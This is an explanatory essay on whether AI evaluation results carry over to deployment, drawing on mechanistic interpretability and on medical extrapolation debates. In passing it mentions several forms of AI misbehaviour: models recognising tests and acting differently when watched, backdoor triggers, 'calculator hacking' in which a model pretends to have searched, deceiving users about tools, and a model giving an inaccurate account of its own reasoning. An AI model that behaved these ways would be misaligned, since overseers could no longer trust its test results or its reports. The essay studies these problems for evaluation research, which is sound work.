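# Using a model's internal mechanisms to judge whether AI evaluation results hold in deployment

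## The argument from shared mechanism to trusted test results

An AI evaluation is a test run under chosen conditions to learn what a model can or will do. Deployment is the model's actual use, with real users, data and tools. The two settings never match exactly, so anyone who relies on an evaluation assumes that its result transfers, or holds in deployment within some stated tolerance. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in the evaluation and those the model receives in deployment, puts transfer in doubt. Medicine and the social sciences call this the problem of external validity. For example, a drug that works on trial volunteers may work less well for patients who are older or sicker.

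Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, offers one way to argue that test results will hold in deployment. If a model runs the same internal computation on test inputs and users' inputs, then the test measured the computation that the model will use in deployment.

Suppose a company tests a language model on sums in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and the model gets nearly all of them right, but the company's users type "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". A person who can do the first can do the second, but *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen language models did far worse on sums in words than on sums in digits.

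The company could not have foreseen the failure from the digit scores alone. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) states the condition formally. Let $E$ assign to each system the evidence that a benchmark records about it, and let $D$ assign to each system the right deployment decision. The benchmark supports the decision only if the same decision is right for all systems with the same evidence, so that $D = \phi \circ E$ for some function $\phi$. Two models with equal scores on digits, one of which fails on words, break this condition, and no further statistic computed from those scores can fix that. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such pairs by their internals, noting that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle heuristics. The company needs new evidence, either from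 tests on sums written in words or from the model's internals.

### The premises

The argument from internals has four premises.

1. On the evaluation, the model behaved in way B.
2. Mechanism M, an internal computation described at a stated level of detail, caused B.
3. M also runs on the inputs that the model receives in deployment.
4. On those inputs M gets the information it works on, and nothing else in the model overrides its result.

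The conclusion is that the model will show B in deployment. In the company's case, B is giving correct sums and M is whatever inside the model does the adding. Nobody can check the third and fourth premises on every future input, so researchers check them on deployment-like inputs, which they take from real use or build to resemble it.

The argument works in one direction only. If M is inactive on sums written in words, the model might still get them right using a different mechanism, but its score on digit sums would not be evidence that it will.

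### What a mechanism is made of

The language models in these studies are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every possible next token. Its weights are numbers set during training, which it uses to compute other numbers, called activations, for each input.

At every token's position there is a long list of activations, the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel: each component reads from the stream, performs a computation and adds its output back. The components sit in a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between positions, so that in "44 + 22 =" a head at the equals sign can bring in information about the 44. MLP blocks (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") work within a single position. Each contains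 thousands of neurons, and a neuron is a single number that rises when the stream holds a certain pattern and then adds a pattern of its own. In symbols, layer $\ell$ changes the stream $x_\ell$ at one position to

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell,$$

where $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP block. Because the contributions add up, a component in an early layer can act directly on one many layers later.

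A circuit is the subset of these parts and connections responsible for a behaviour. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found circuits of MLP neurons in which separate groups handle the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum. They could change the model's answer at one digit by intervening on the group that handles it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum as near 92. In a second path, which handles the last digits, one unit responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The two paths combine to give 95. These units are features, patterns of activation that often stand for a recognisable concept. Lindsey and colleagues preferred them to neurons because a single neuron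 typically does several unrelated jobs. They obtained the features by training a more readable substitute for the model's MLP neurons, so any circuit they draw is a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention on that model confirms it.

### Reading and changing internal values

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. Researchers record the activations at a chosen place for many inputs, then train a simple classifier to predict some property from them. For example, de Varda and colleagues trained probes on one model's activations at the last token of 2,000 digit sums to predict whether it would answer correctly. A successful probe shows that the property can be read at that place, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common problem in which a probe is highly accurate, yet pushing the activations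 along the direction it found does not reliably change behaviour.

Ablation switches off part of a network, often by setting its activations to zero, to see what changes. Removing almost any part does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the fall in accuracy from switching off the parts under study with the fall from switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same type.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Take $x$ as "44 + 22 =" and $x'$ as "44 − 22 =", and let $m$ be the log-probability that the model gives to 66 minus the log-probability that it gives to 22. This preference is high on $x$ and low on $x'$. Researchers run the model on $x'$ but overwrite the activations of some chosen neurons with the values those neurons had on $x$. The fraction of the preference that the patch restores is

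$$\frac{m(\text{patched}) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference to its level on the original sum.

Steering adds or removes a direction in the model's activations to change what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of intervention on the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which is also active outside arithmetic problems. For instance, it is active when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, since adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

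All four methods read or write activations, so they require the model's weights or the cooperation of whoever holds them. A customer who can only exchange text with a company's server can't use them. The thirteen models that de Varda and colleagues studied are publicly available, and Lindsey and colleagues worked on Claude from inside Anthropic. Asking the model how it reached an answer is a poor substitute. When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the researchers traced the answer to the same rough estimate and last-digit features as before.

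### How each premise can fail while the others hold

The first premise, that the model behaved as reported, can be false if the test is marked badly. Suppose the marking script compares only the last digit of each answer, and the model's adding mechanism gets the last digit right but often gets the tens digit wrong. On sums written in words, the mechanism runs exactly as it did on digits, without interference, and makes the same mistakes that the reported score had hidden.

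The second premise, that M produces the behaviour, can be false if the model has memorised the test answers. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), scores on held-out test sets cannot reliably distinguish memorisation from generalisation, and popular training corpora contain over half of some benchmarks. If the company's test sums were in the training data, the model could reproduce the answers from memory. It might also have a weak adding mechanism that runs undisturbed on users' sums but gets many of them wrong.

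Researchers can also find the right part of the model but misdescribe what it does. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates English into Spanish, with training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the system choose the masculine article *el*. On this data, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" fit the neuron equally well. The two descriptions imply different behavior when a sentence is about a woman who is a doctor, so a prediction about deployment depends on which one is true.

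The third premise requires that M run on the new input, which is hard to judge from how the input looks. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found similar circuits for a calculation written in numerals and the same calculation written in words. When they kept the numerals but asked the model to spell out the expression instead of calculating it, they found a different circuit. So a model can use M on an input in an unfamiliar format and fail to use it on one in a familiar format. The third premise matters a great deal for sums in words, because de Varda and colleagues found that the model almost always gets these wrong when the digit circuit is inactive.

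They also found that an active digit circuit does not guarantee a right answer. The fourth premise helps explain why, since a mechanism can lack the information it needs. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model must establish that it needs to add, and which numbers to add, before its addition circuit can operate. If earlier layers turn "forty-four" into 40, the circuit will correctly add 40 and 22, and the model will answer 62 instead of 66.

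A mechanism can also work correctly but have its output overridden by something else. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, trained models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Results on Alice prompts would be weak evidence of how such a model answers Bob prompts. The fourth premise fails if the model still computes the accurate answer after "Bob:" but a later step discards it, and the third fails if it never computes that answer. Evaluation awareness, in which a model distinguishes tests from real use, raises the same worry, with the test itself as the cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as one of the main limits of behavioural evaluation.

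### Same output, same representation, same computation

The third premise is about computation. People often defend it with evidence that two runs share an output or an internal representation, but sharing either is weaker than sharing a computation.

A model can produce the same output for unrelated reasons. An image classifier in Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, can label a picture "airplane" because of the airplane in it, or because of a checkerboard patch that an attacker trained it to respond to. The standard illustration in AI safety comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a research note by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A model predicts that security cameras will keep showing a diamond in a vault. It normally predicts this because the diamond will stay there, but on one occasion it predicts the same picture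 because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The note proposes checking whether each new prediction arises for the normal reason, which cannot be determined by comparing the predicted pictures.

Two runs share a representation when internal values stand for the same thing in both. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The model might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, with the Texas features active but having no effect on the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that telling such routes apart requires knowing which features activate which. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly criticises current methods for splitting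 activations into features because they identify what is active but not which mechanism is active. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the answer depended on the state features, although they also saw signs that the direct link was operating at the same time.

Two runs share a computation when both go through the same steps and each step leads to the next in the same way. Their outputs can still differ. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but in "(4 + 5) * 3" they also feed into a further step, and the model outputs 27. Two runs can also share only part of a computation. When Lindsey and colleagues compared translations of the same text, they found that features near the model's input and output were specific to each language, while those in the middle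 layers were shared much more. Anyone claiming that two computations are the same therefore has to specify which part they mean and at what level of detail. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats what makes two circuits "the same" as an open question.

Even a finding that two inputs use the same parts of a model does not show that the model performs the same computation on both. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure whether digits and words engage the same units but cannot infer from this what those units compute. If the same neurons are active on "44 + 22" and on "forty-four plus twenty-two", the company still has to find out whether they are adding in both cases.

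## Deciding whether behavioural evidence is enough

If a model can add "44 + 22" but not "forty-four plus twenty-two", the company that built it can find the problem by writing a second test with the sums in words, without looking inside the model. Behavioural evidence, which comes from inputs and outputs alone, takes less work to gather than evidence from internals and requires no access to the weights. If it can settle whether a test result holds in deployment, the company has no reason to study the model's mechanisms.

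### The regress of tests

Suppose the company writes 500 sums in words. The new test is an improvement only if it resembles what users type in the ways that affect the model's answers. Some users leave out the hyphens, some misspell "forty", and some put the sum inside a question about a restaurant bill. To learn whether these differences matter, the company has to test the model with and without them, on more inputs that somebody chose. Those inputs must also resemble real use, and the company would need a further test to check that they do.

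The company can end the regress by scoring the model on the real inputs, but then it no longer needs the earlier tests to know how the model does on those inputs. Otherwise it has to assume the likeness at some point. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls it "simple induction" to carry a result over to a new population unless there is a specific reason not to. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that this policy makes extrapolation easier the less a researcher knows about the two populations, because the researcher can name fewer differences between them. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, add that nobody follows the policy consistently, since nobody assumes that a drug's effects in plants will always appear in people. Researchers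 who use simple induction already rely on some judgement of similarity that they got elsewhere.

### Reweighting a test score

Statistics offers a partial way out. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can recalculate a result from one population so that it holds for another. In the simplest case the two populations contain the same groups in different proportions. Let $z$ be the group, let $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ be the probability of outcome $y$ in group $z$ when researchers impose condition $x$ in the study, and let $P^*(z)$ be the share of group $z$ in the target population. Then the transport formula is

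$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

For the company, $x$ is giving the model a problem, $y$ is a correct answer, and $z$ is the kind of problem: one written in digits or one written in words. Suppose the model gets 90% of digit problems right and 40% of word problems. A test with 80% digit problems and 20% word problems gives a score of

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80.$$

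If users send the opposite mix, the formula gives

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.50.$$

The company could therefore predict a fall from 80% to 50% before release if it had test scores for each kind of problem and an estimate of how often users send each kind. It would not need to know anything about the model's internals.

On the right-hand side of the formula, only the group shares have a star. The accuracy within each group comes from the test, so the prediction is right only if the model does as well on users' word problems as on the test's. Suppose every word problem in the test used two-digit numbers, but half of the users' word problems have four-digit numbers, and the model gets only 10% of those right. Its accuracy on users' word problems is then 25%, and its overall accuracy is 38% instead of the predicted 50%. The company can split the group by the size of the numbers and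 reweight again, but only if it suspects that size matters. It must then assume that the model does as well on users' problems as on the test's within each smaller group.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, finds this gap in methods that economists use to predict the effects of policies. Take a policy whose effect on pupils' marks depends on the quality of their teachers, $W$, so that the effect of one unit of the policy is

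$$\beta + \gamma W.$$

If $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $W = 3$ where researchers ran the study, the effect there is 5. For a district where $W = 1$, reweighting predicts an effect of 3. But $\gamma$ may also differ, and if it is −1 in the new district, the true effect is 1. Populations can also differ in which causes have which effects. Reweighting corrects for differences in $W$ and assumes the rest of the mechanism is the same. Khosrowi gives the example of extra tuition, which may raise marks in one school system and lower them in another where classmates stigmatise the pupils who need it.

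The company is better placed than the economist because its model has the same weights in the test and in use. Apart from any randomness in how it picks its words, the model treats the same input in the same way. Accuracy within a group can change only because users' inputs in that group differ from the test's, or because something around them differs, such as the earlier conversation or the tools available. If the company made every distinct input its own group, the formula would be correct but useless, because the company would have to test every input. A useful group contains inputs that the model handles in the same way, and "digits" and "words" are guesses at such groups, made without looking inside the model. Kisako and colleagues show how these guesses can be wrong, since the circuits they found varied more with the task than with the format of the numbers.

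The company can test the formula without examining circuits, by varying the word problems in many ways and checking whether accuracy stays near 40%. But it still chooses those inputs, so the results support the formula only to the extent that users' inputs vary in the same ways.

### The extrapolator's circle

The natural remedy is to check whether the same mechanism operates in the target. Steel calls the problem with this remedy the extrapolator's circle. Researchers extrapolate because they can't study the target fully. If they need to know how the cause works in the target before extrapolating, they must already have the knowledge that the extrapolation was supposed to provide.

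Khosrowi gives a schematic version of the objection. Suppose researchers find that X causes Z and Z causes Y in population A, and they want to know whether X causes Y in population B. If they check both links in B, they have their answer from B alone and could have skipped the study of A. Khosrowi traces the objection to Steel and to Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, who wrote about animal experiments in the 1990s. LaFollette and Shanks accepted animals as a source of hypotheses about human disease but doubted that experiments on animals could test those hypotheses.

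Steel's reply is a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism step by step in the population they can study. They then compare that population with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in ways that would affect the result. Comparing one late stage can be enough if the cause affects the outcome only through that stage, because an important difference earlier in the chain should show up there.

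Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a toxin that mould produces in food. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically test the toxin on people, and in animal experiments it caused cancer in rats but not in mice. They therefore compared how the three species process it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the product attached to DNA at particular sites, and these cells had unusually many mutations of one type. The same mutations appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat was the better guide to humans.

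Howick and colleagues deny that this escapes the circle. The evidence that the first phase was similar across species came from a study that included humans, as did the evidence about the second phase. Howick and colleagues argue that the rodents were redundant once researchers had studied humans. But they also complain that the human evidence for preferring rats came from blood samples and did not include clinical outcomes. These complaints are in tension, because blood samples can show how human tissue handles a toxin but can't link the toxin to cancer in a whole animal. The experiments on rats supplied that link.

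Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, argues that evidence from the target can be strong enough to show that two mechanisms are alike but too weak to establish the effect in the target by itself. In such cases the original study adds evidence, and the reasoning is not circular. The conclusion still depends on the steps that nobody compared, such as the one from mutation to tumour in humans.

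Howick and colleagues also object that researchers often get mechanisms wrong. Doctors once gave antiarrhythmic drugs to patients who had had heart attacks, because the drugs suppress extra heartbeats, which were thought to lead to sudden death. In a randomised trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those on either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, against 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had set off a second mechanism that nobody had suspected. A comparison at one late stage would miss any such mechanism that bypasses that stage.

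Transformers make this problem worse in one respect, because information can nearly always bypass a particular attention head or group of neurons through the residual stream. All information passes through the stream, but it carries all of the model's intermediate results together. Any two inputs will produce some difference in it, so researchers still have to work out which differences matter.

Howick and colleagues also warn that mechanisms found in the laboratory may behave differently outside it. In laboratory studies, St John's wort speeds up liver enzymes that break down many steroids, but a clinical study found no drop in patients' levels of androgenic steroids. Circuits that researchers find on short, tidy prompts may likewise behave differently in deployment.

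Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically, as when an epilepsy drug causes seizures, but this is less of a worry for language models. A defender of mechanisms can say that some unknown difference explains each such case, but Howick and colleagues answer that this assumes the body is deterministic. A component of a neural network is deterministic by design, or very nearly so, which means that the same activations produce the same output. When a familiar circuit gives a surprising result, researchers know that its inputs have changed or that another part of the model has affected the result, and they can look for the change.

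### Correlation, mechanism, or both

Medicine has a long-running dispute over whether causal claims need mechanistic evidence in the first place. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that they normally do. According to the Russo-Williamson thesis, establishing that A causes B normally takes evidence of two things: that A and B are correlated, and that some mechanism connects A to B and can account for the correlation. Williamson's definition of the correlation is that A and B remain dependent once researchers have taken account of the possible confounders $C$, which are other factors linked to both:

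$$A \not\perp B \mid C.$$

The thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists. It does not require a full description of it.

The argument for the thesis is that a correlation has many possible explanations besides causation, such as chance or an unmeasured confounder. In one of Williamson's examples, two large studies linked the heaviest mobile phone use to certain cancers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judged the evidence for a mechanism weak. It considered chance or bias the more likely explanation and did not treat the causal claim as established.

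Williamson extends the thesis to extrapolation. Researchers first establish the causal claim in the source population, then need evidence that the mechanism in the target is similar and that no other mechanism there cancels it out. IARC's decisions on two chemicals fit this account. IARC classed benzo[a]pyrene as a human carcinogen without any human studies linking it to cancer, because it had excellent animal studies and strong evidence that the human mechanism was similar. D-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have, and IARC did not extrapolate to humans.

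Other decisions show that such judgements can be unstable. IARC lowered its rating of the chemical DEHP in 2000 because the mechanism behind liver tumours in rats and mice seemed irrelevant to humans. A later working group raised the rating again after researchers found further pathways, some of which operate in humans. With acrylonitrile, IARC gave data on outcomes more weight than the argument from mechanisms. It had judged the chemical likely to cause cancer in people, partly because it did so in rats, but changed its judgement after further human studies suggested that smoking explained the earlier correlations.

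Evidence-based medicine, which ranks medical evidence by the type of study it comes from, gives mechanisms a much smaller role. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms at the lowest level of its hierarchy. Some philosophers also dispute that mechanisms make extrapolation safe. *On ‘Stabilising’ medical mechanisms, truth-makers and epistemic causality* (2012) challenges Russo and Williamson's view that a mechanism is evidence that a causal relation is stable across populations.

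The most useful criticism for judging AI evaluations is that mechanistic evidence is helpful but not indispensable, as Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) argue in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*. For example, suppose a treatment for high blood pressure works differently in different ethnic groups. Knowledge of mechanisms led researchers to compare those groups in trials, but the trial results tested the treatment, and past statistics or clinical experience could have suggested the same comparison. Similarly, a study of circuits might prompt the company to score digit problems and word problems separately, but it could then judge the model by its ordinary scores on each.

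They also argue that mechanisms are as sensitive to context as correlations are. For example, exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight because it burns calories. The same mechanism operates in people who choose their own meals, but exercise also increases their appetite, so they may gain weight.

However, Pérez-González and Iranzo defend mechanistic evidence as a reason not to extrapolate. Researchers need only one relevant difference between two mechanisms to show that an extrapolation is unjustified, whereas to show that the mechanisms are alike enough, they must compare all or most of the stages at which they might differ and rule out interference from undiscovered mechanisms. If they find a relevant difference, the extrapolation could still hold only if unknown mechanisms exactly cancelled it, which is unlikely in a complex system. For example, a nutrition programme that had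 worked in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu had little effect in Bangladesh, partly because men did the shopping there and mothers-in-law often ran the household, so the food and advice aimed at mothers did not benefit their children as intended. Anyone who had known this in advance would have had good reason to doubt that the Indian result would carry over.

De Varda and colleagues found the same asymmetry in arithmetic. The model almost always answered wrongly when a digit circuit was inactive, but an active circuit did not guarantee a right answer. This is stronger than Pérez-González and Iranzo's general claim. A difference in mechanism normally shows only that the old result is no longer evidence about the target, because the effect may still occur there for some other reason.

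### Why not just watch the model?

The circle is harder to escape with a language model than with aflatoxin. Researchers can't tell from cells in a dish whether a person will get cancer. But to record a model's activations on a user's question, they have to run the model on that question, which also produces the answer the user would have seen. If the company has that answer, it is unclear why it would need the activations.

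One reply is that the company may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Checking a summary of a long contract, for example, takes a lawyer's time. The company could instead compare how the model processes unchecked contracts with how it processes contracts on which lawyers have already approved its work. This requires no new checking by lawyers, but it is another extrapolation, because it assumes that the link between the model's internals and good answers also holds on the unchecked contracts.

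Marking a small random sample is a strong competitor. Suppose users have sent 10,000 contracts and lawyers mark 100 summaries, of which 80 are good. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

so the company knows its accuracy on the whole set to within about 8 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, without any theory of how the model works. The sample can't show which of the other 9,900 summaries are bad. Internals might, and this would be a real gain over an average. They would have to do it better than cheap behavioural checks, such as asking for the summary twice in different words and looking for contradictions. Whether internals that cause an answer predict its quality better than internals that merely accompany it is a question for experiments.

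Another reply is that ruling out rare failures by testing takes a very large number of requests. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each request, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, it would need about three million requests without a failure. If researchers understood the computation behind a failure, they might be able to identify its triggers without waiting for it to happen.

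But researchers have to find that computation first. If none of the 3,000 requests triggers it, recording activations on those requests won't reveal it either. Researchers can try to force the behaviour by changing activations directly, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such experiments support only limited conclusions. For example, if changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, researchers have shown that this happens under the conditions they tested, but not that they found the only mechanism behind refusal or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

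Some behaviours are too dangerous to allow even once, such as a model attacking real computers it has access to. The company can usually test for these behaviours in a simulation, but the model may recognise the simulation and behave differently because of it. Repeating the same simulation would not remove this doubt, so evidence from the model's internals is more useful here than it is for arithmetic.

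The remaining reply is about inputs that don't exist yet. Khosrowi distinguishes attributive extrapolation, which explains effects already observed in the target, from predictive extrapolation, which forecasts the effects of something not yet tried there. Aflatoxin was an attributive case, because people had already eaten it and some had developed cancer. His predictive example is a plan to hand out free bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Existing statistics can't show how people will use nets in a region that has never had them.

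The company is in a similar position with next year's inputs, since it cannot yet observe the model's answers to them or its activations. But it can write many plausible inputs now and run the model on them, which is much easier than handing out nets. It still cannot test inputs that nobody thinks to write.

Knowing the mechanism can reduce the number of inputs the company has to test. Khosrowi suggests testing part of the bed-net mechanism separately, by exposing mosquitoes from the region to the insecticide. Suppose, similarly, that researchers have shown that the model converts each number word into a quantity and then adds the two quantities, using the same adding circuit for words and digits. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. If the model converts each number word the same way in either position, the company can check the 100 conversions separately and test the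 adding circuit on digits, where it has plenty of data. It would then have grounds for trusting the model on thousands of word sums that nobody had tested.

This is the best reason to look inside a model, since examining the activations here does something that observing the answers can't. But it works only if the description of the mechanism is right. If the model has memorised some sums, or reads "forty" differently when "four" follows it, the 100 checks won't reveal that.

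### When a record of past scores is enough

A company that has released many models may have better evidence than any of this, because it can compare each model's test score with the accuracy it later measured in use. Suppose that over twenty releases, accuracy in use was always within 3 points of what the company had predicted from the test score. That record is direct evidence about whether test results carry over to real use, so the company can rely on the test for the next release without having to argue that the test resembles real use or know why its predictions have been accurate.

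Such a record is enough if the next release is of the same kind as the earlier ones and goes to similar users, the company measured results in deployment independently of the test, and the company can tolerate an occasional miss. Howick and colleagues suggest introducing a medical treatment slowly and adjusting it as results come in. A company can take the same approach with a model by releasing it to a few users first and stopping if their results depart from the record.

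The record is much less informative about rare disasters. If twenty releases passed without one, the probability of a disaster could still be as high as 14% per release at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as before. The record also covers only the models the company chose to release. If those models all scored between 70% and 85% on the test, the record is a poor guide to a model that scores 97%.

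A good record with one group of users may not hold for new users. The anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen was effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but it killed a number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it widely. More trials on the same age group would not have revealed the danger. Howick and colleagues, despite their doubts about mechanisms, think doctors should have suspected it from what they knew of the body, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have weaker livers.

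The company can also make its own record unreliable by acting on it. Steel discusses interventions that change the causal relations researchers had used to predict their effects. In a Malaysian village, an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first nearly everyone gained. But the second crop made quick harvesting essential, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and the customs that had tied the two groups together faded. A test score can similarly stop reflecting performance in real use. Once developers choose training methods because they raise the score, or test questions end up in the training data, the score can rise without any improvement for users.

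In each of these cases, evidence about mechanisms might have warned the company, but more pairs of old scores and old results would not have. If a new model computes its test answers differently from its predecessors, their record is weak evidence about it, even if its score looks typical. Comparing computations between two models is hard because a neuron in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. It is easier to compare how a single model processes inputs from old and new users, since both sets of inputs run through the same parts.

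## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare

Before comparing activations, the company has to decide what it wants to show. "The test result transfers" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify which behaviour should carry over, to which uses, or how closely. The company could check the claim that, when users of its chat app type a sum of two numbers below 1,000, in digits or in English words, the share of correct answers in the first month will be within 3 percentage points of the test score.

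### Behaviour, range and tolerance

OpenAI has published forecasts that specify all three. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools, and used these rates as forecasts for the model after release. In December 2025, some of the same researchers had published a report on evaluations built from production traffic.

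For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the 20 categories and a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release. Another model graded the replies, using the same instructions before and after release. The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use, because the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

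They mostly measured error as a ratio. If $r_1$ is the forecast rate and $r_2$ the observed one, the error is

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The gap is only 0.03 percentage points, so the forecast would have passed under a tolerance of 3 points, which is sensible for sums.

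A forecast should also be compared with a baseline. The simplest is to assume that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average on the score they had chosen in advance. Their forecasts did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error in 8 of 11 such categories.

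They had registered the plan publicly. They revised their forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and they later reported two mistakes in the comparison figures. In one, they had entered a previous rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made their method look better by comparison.

A claim about mechanisms needs the same care. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. For example, the estimand could be how far accuracy on users' word sums falls when we ablate the neurons that digit sums depend on. Asking only whether the adding circuit works on words leaves that quantity unspecified. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

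### The system that users get

The company can assume the weights are the same in testing and deployment only if it releases the exact model it tested. It may instead quantise the model, storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Quantisation slightly shifts the activations. The company may also fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples. Any circuit that researchers found before fine-tuning is then only a hypothesis about the new version. Even with identical weights, the company usually adds a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) and may connect tools such as web search.

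Laboratory studies often use simpler systems than those deployed. De Varda and colleagues studied base models, which have learned only to continue text. They put one solved example before every sum and always took the model's most probable next token. A chat product may differ in all three respects, so its maker would have to repeat the measurements on the product.

Differences of this kind can matter more than differences in what users write. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment. The model and the source of the conversations were the same as in real use, so the gap in the rates came mainly from the test set-up. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating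 replies, which differed from the production software.

A mechanistic study can use the same design. Researchers would first run the test version and the released version on identical messages, then compare how the released version handles different messages.

Tools are harder to reproduce because their responses depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate tool responses for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to pick the real transcript from a pair. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5%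 of the time when it had all of them, which is close to guessing. The tested model's activations might still differ between real and simulated tools, even if a judge can't tell the transcripts apart.

### Where to get deployment-like inputs

Logs of real use approximate deployment most closely. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across three releases, their forecasts correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

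They also compared their method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which OpenAI took from real traffic too, but selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 12 times and the Challenging Prompts 7 times. This suggests that a sample of realistic inputs should also reflect how often each kind of input occurs.

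Logs only record what people asked of earlier models, and people will use a more capable model for new things. Rates also drift while a single model is in use, and in the median category they varied more within one deployment than between consecutive deployments. Like any sample, logs will usually miss very rare failures.

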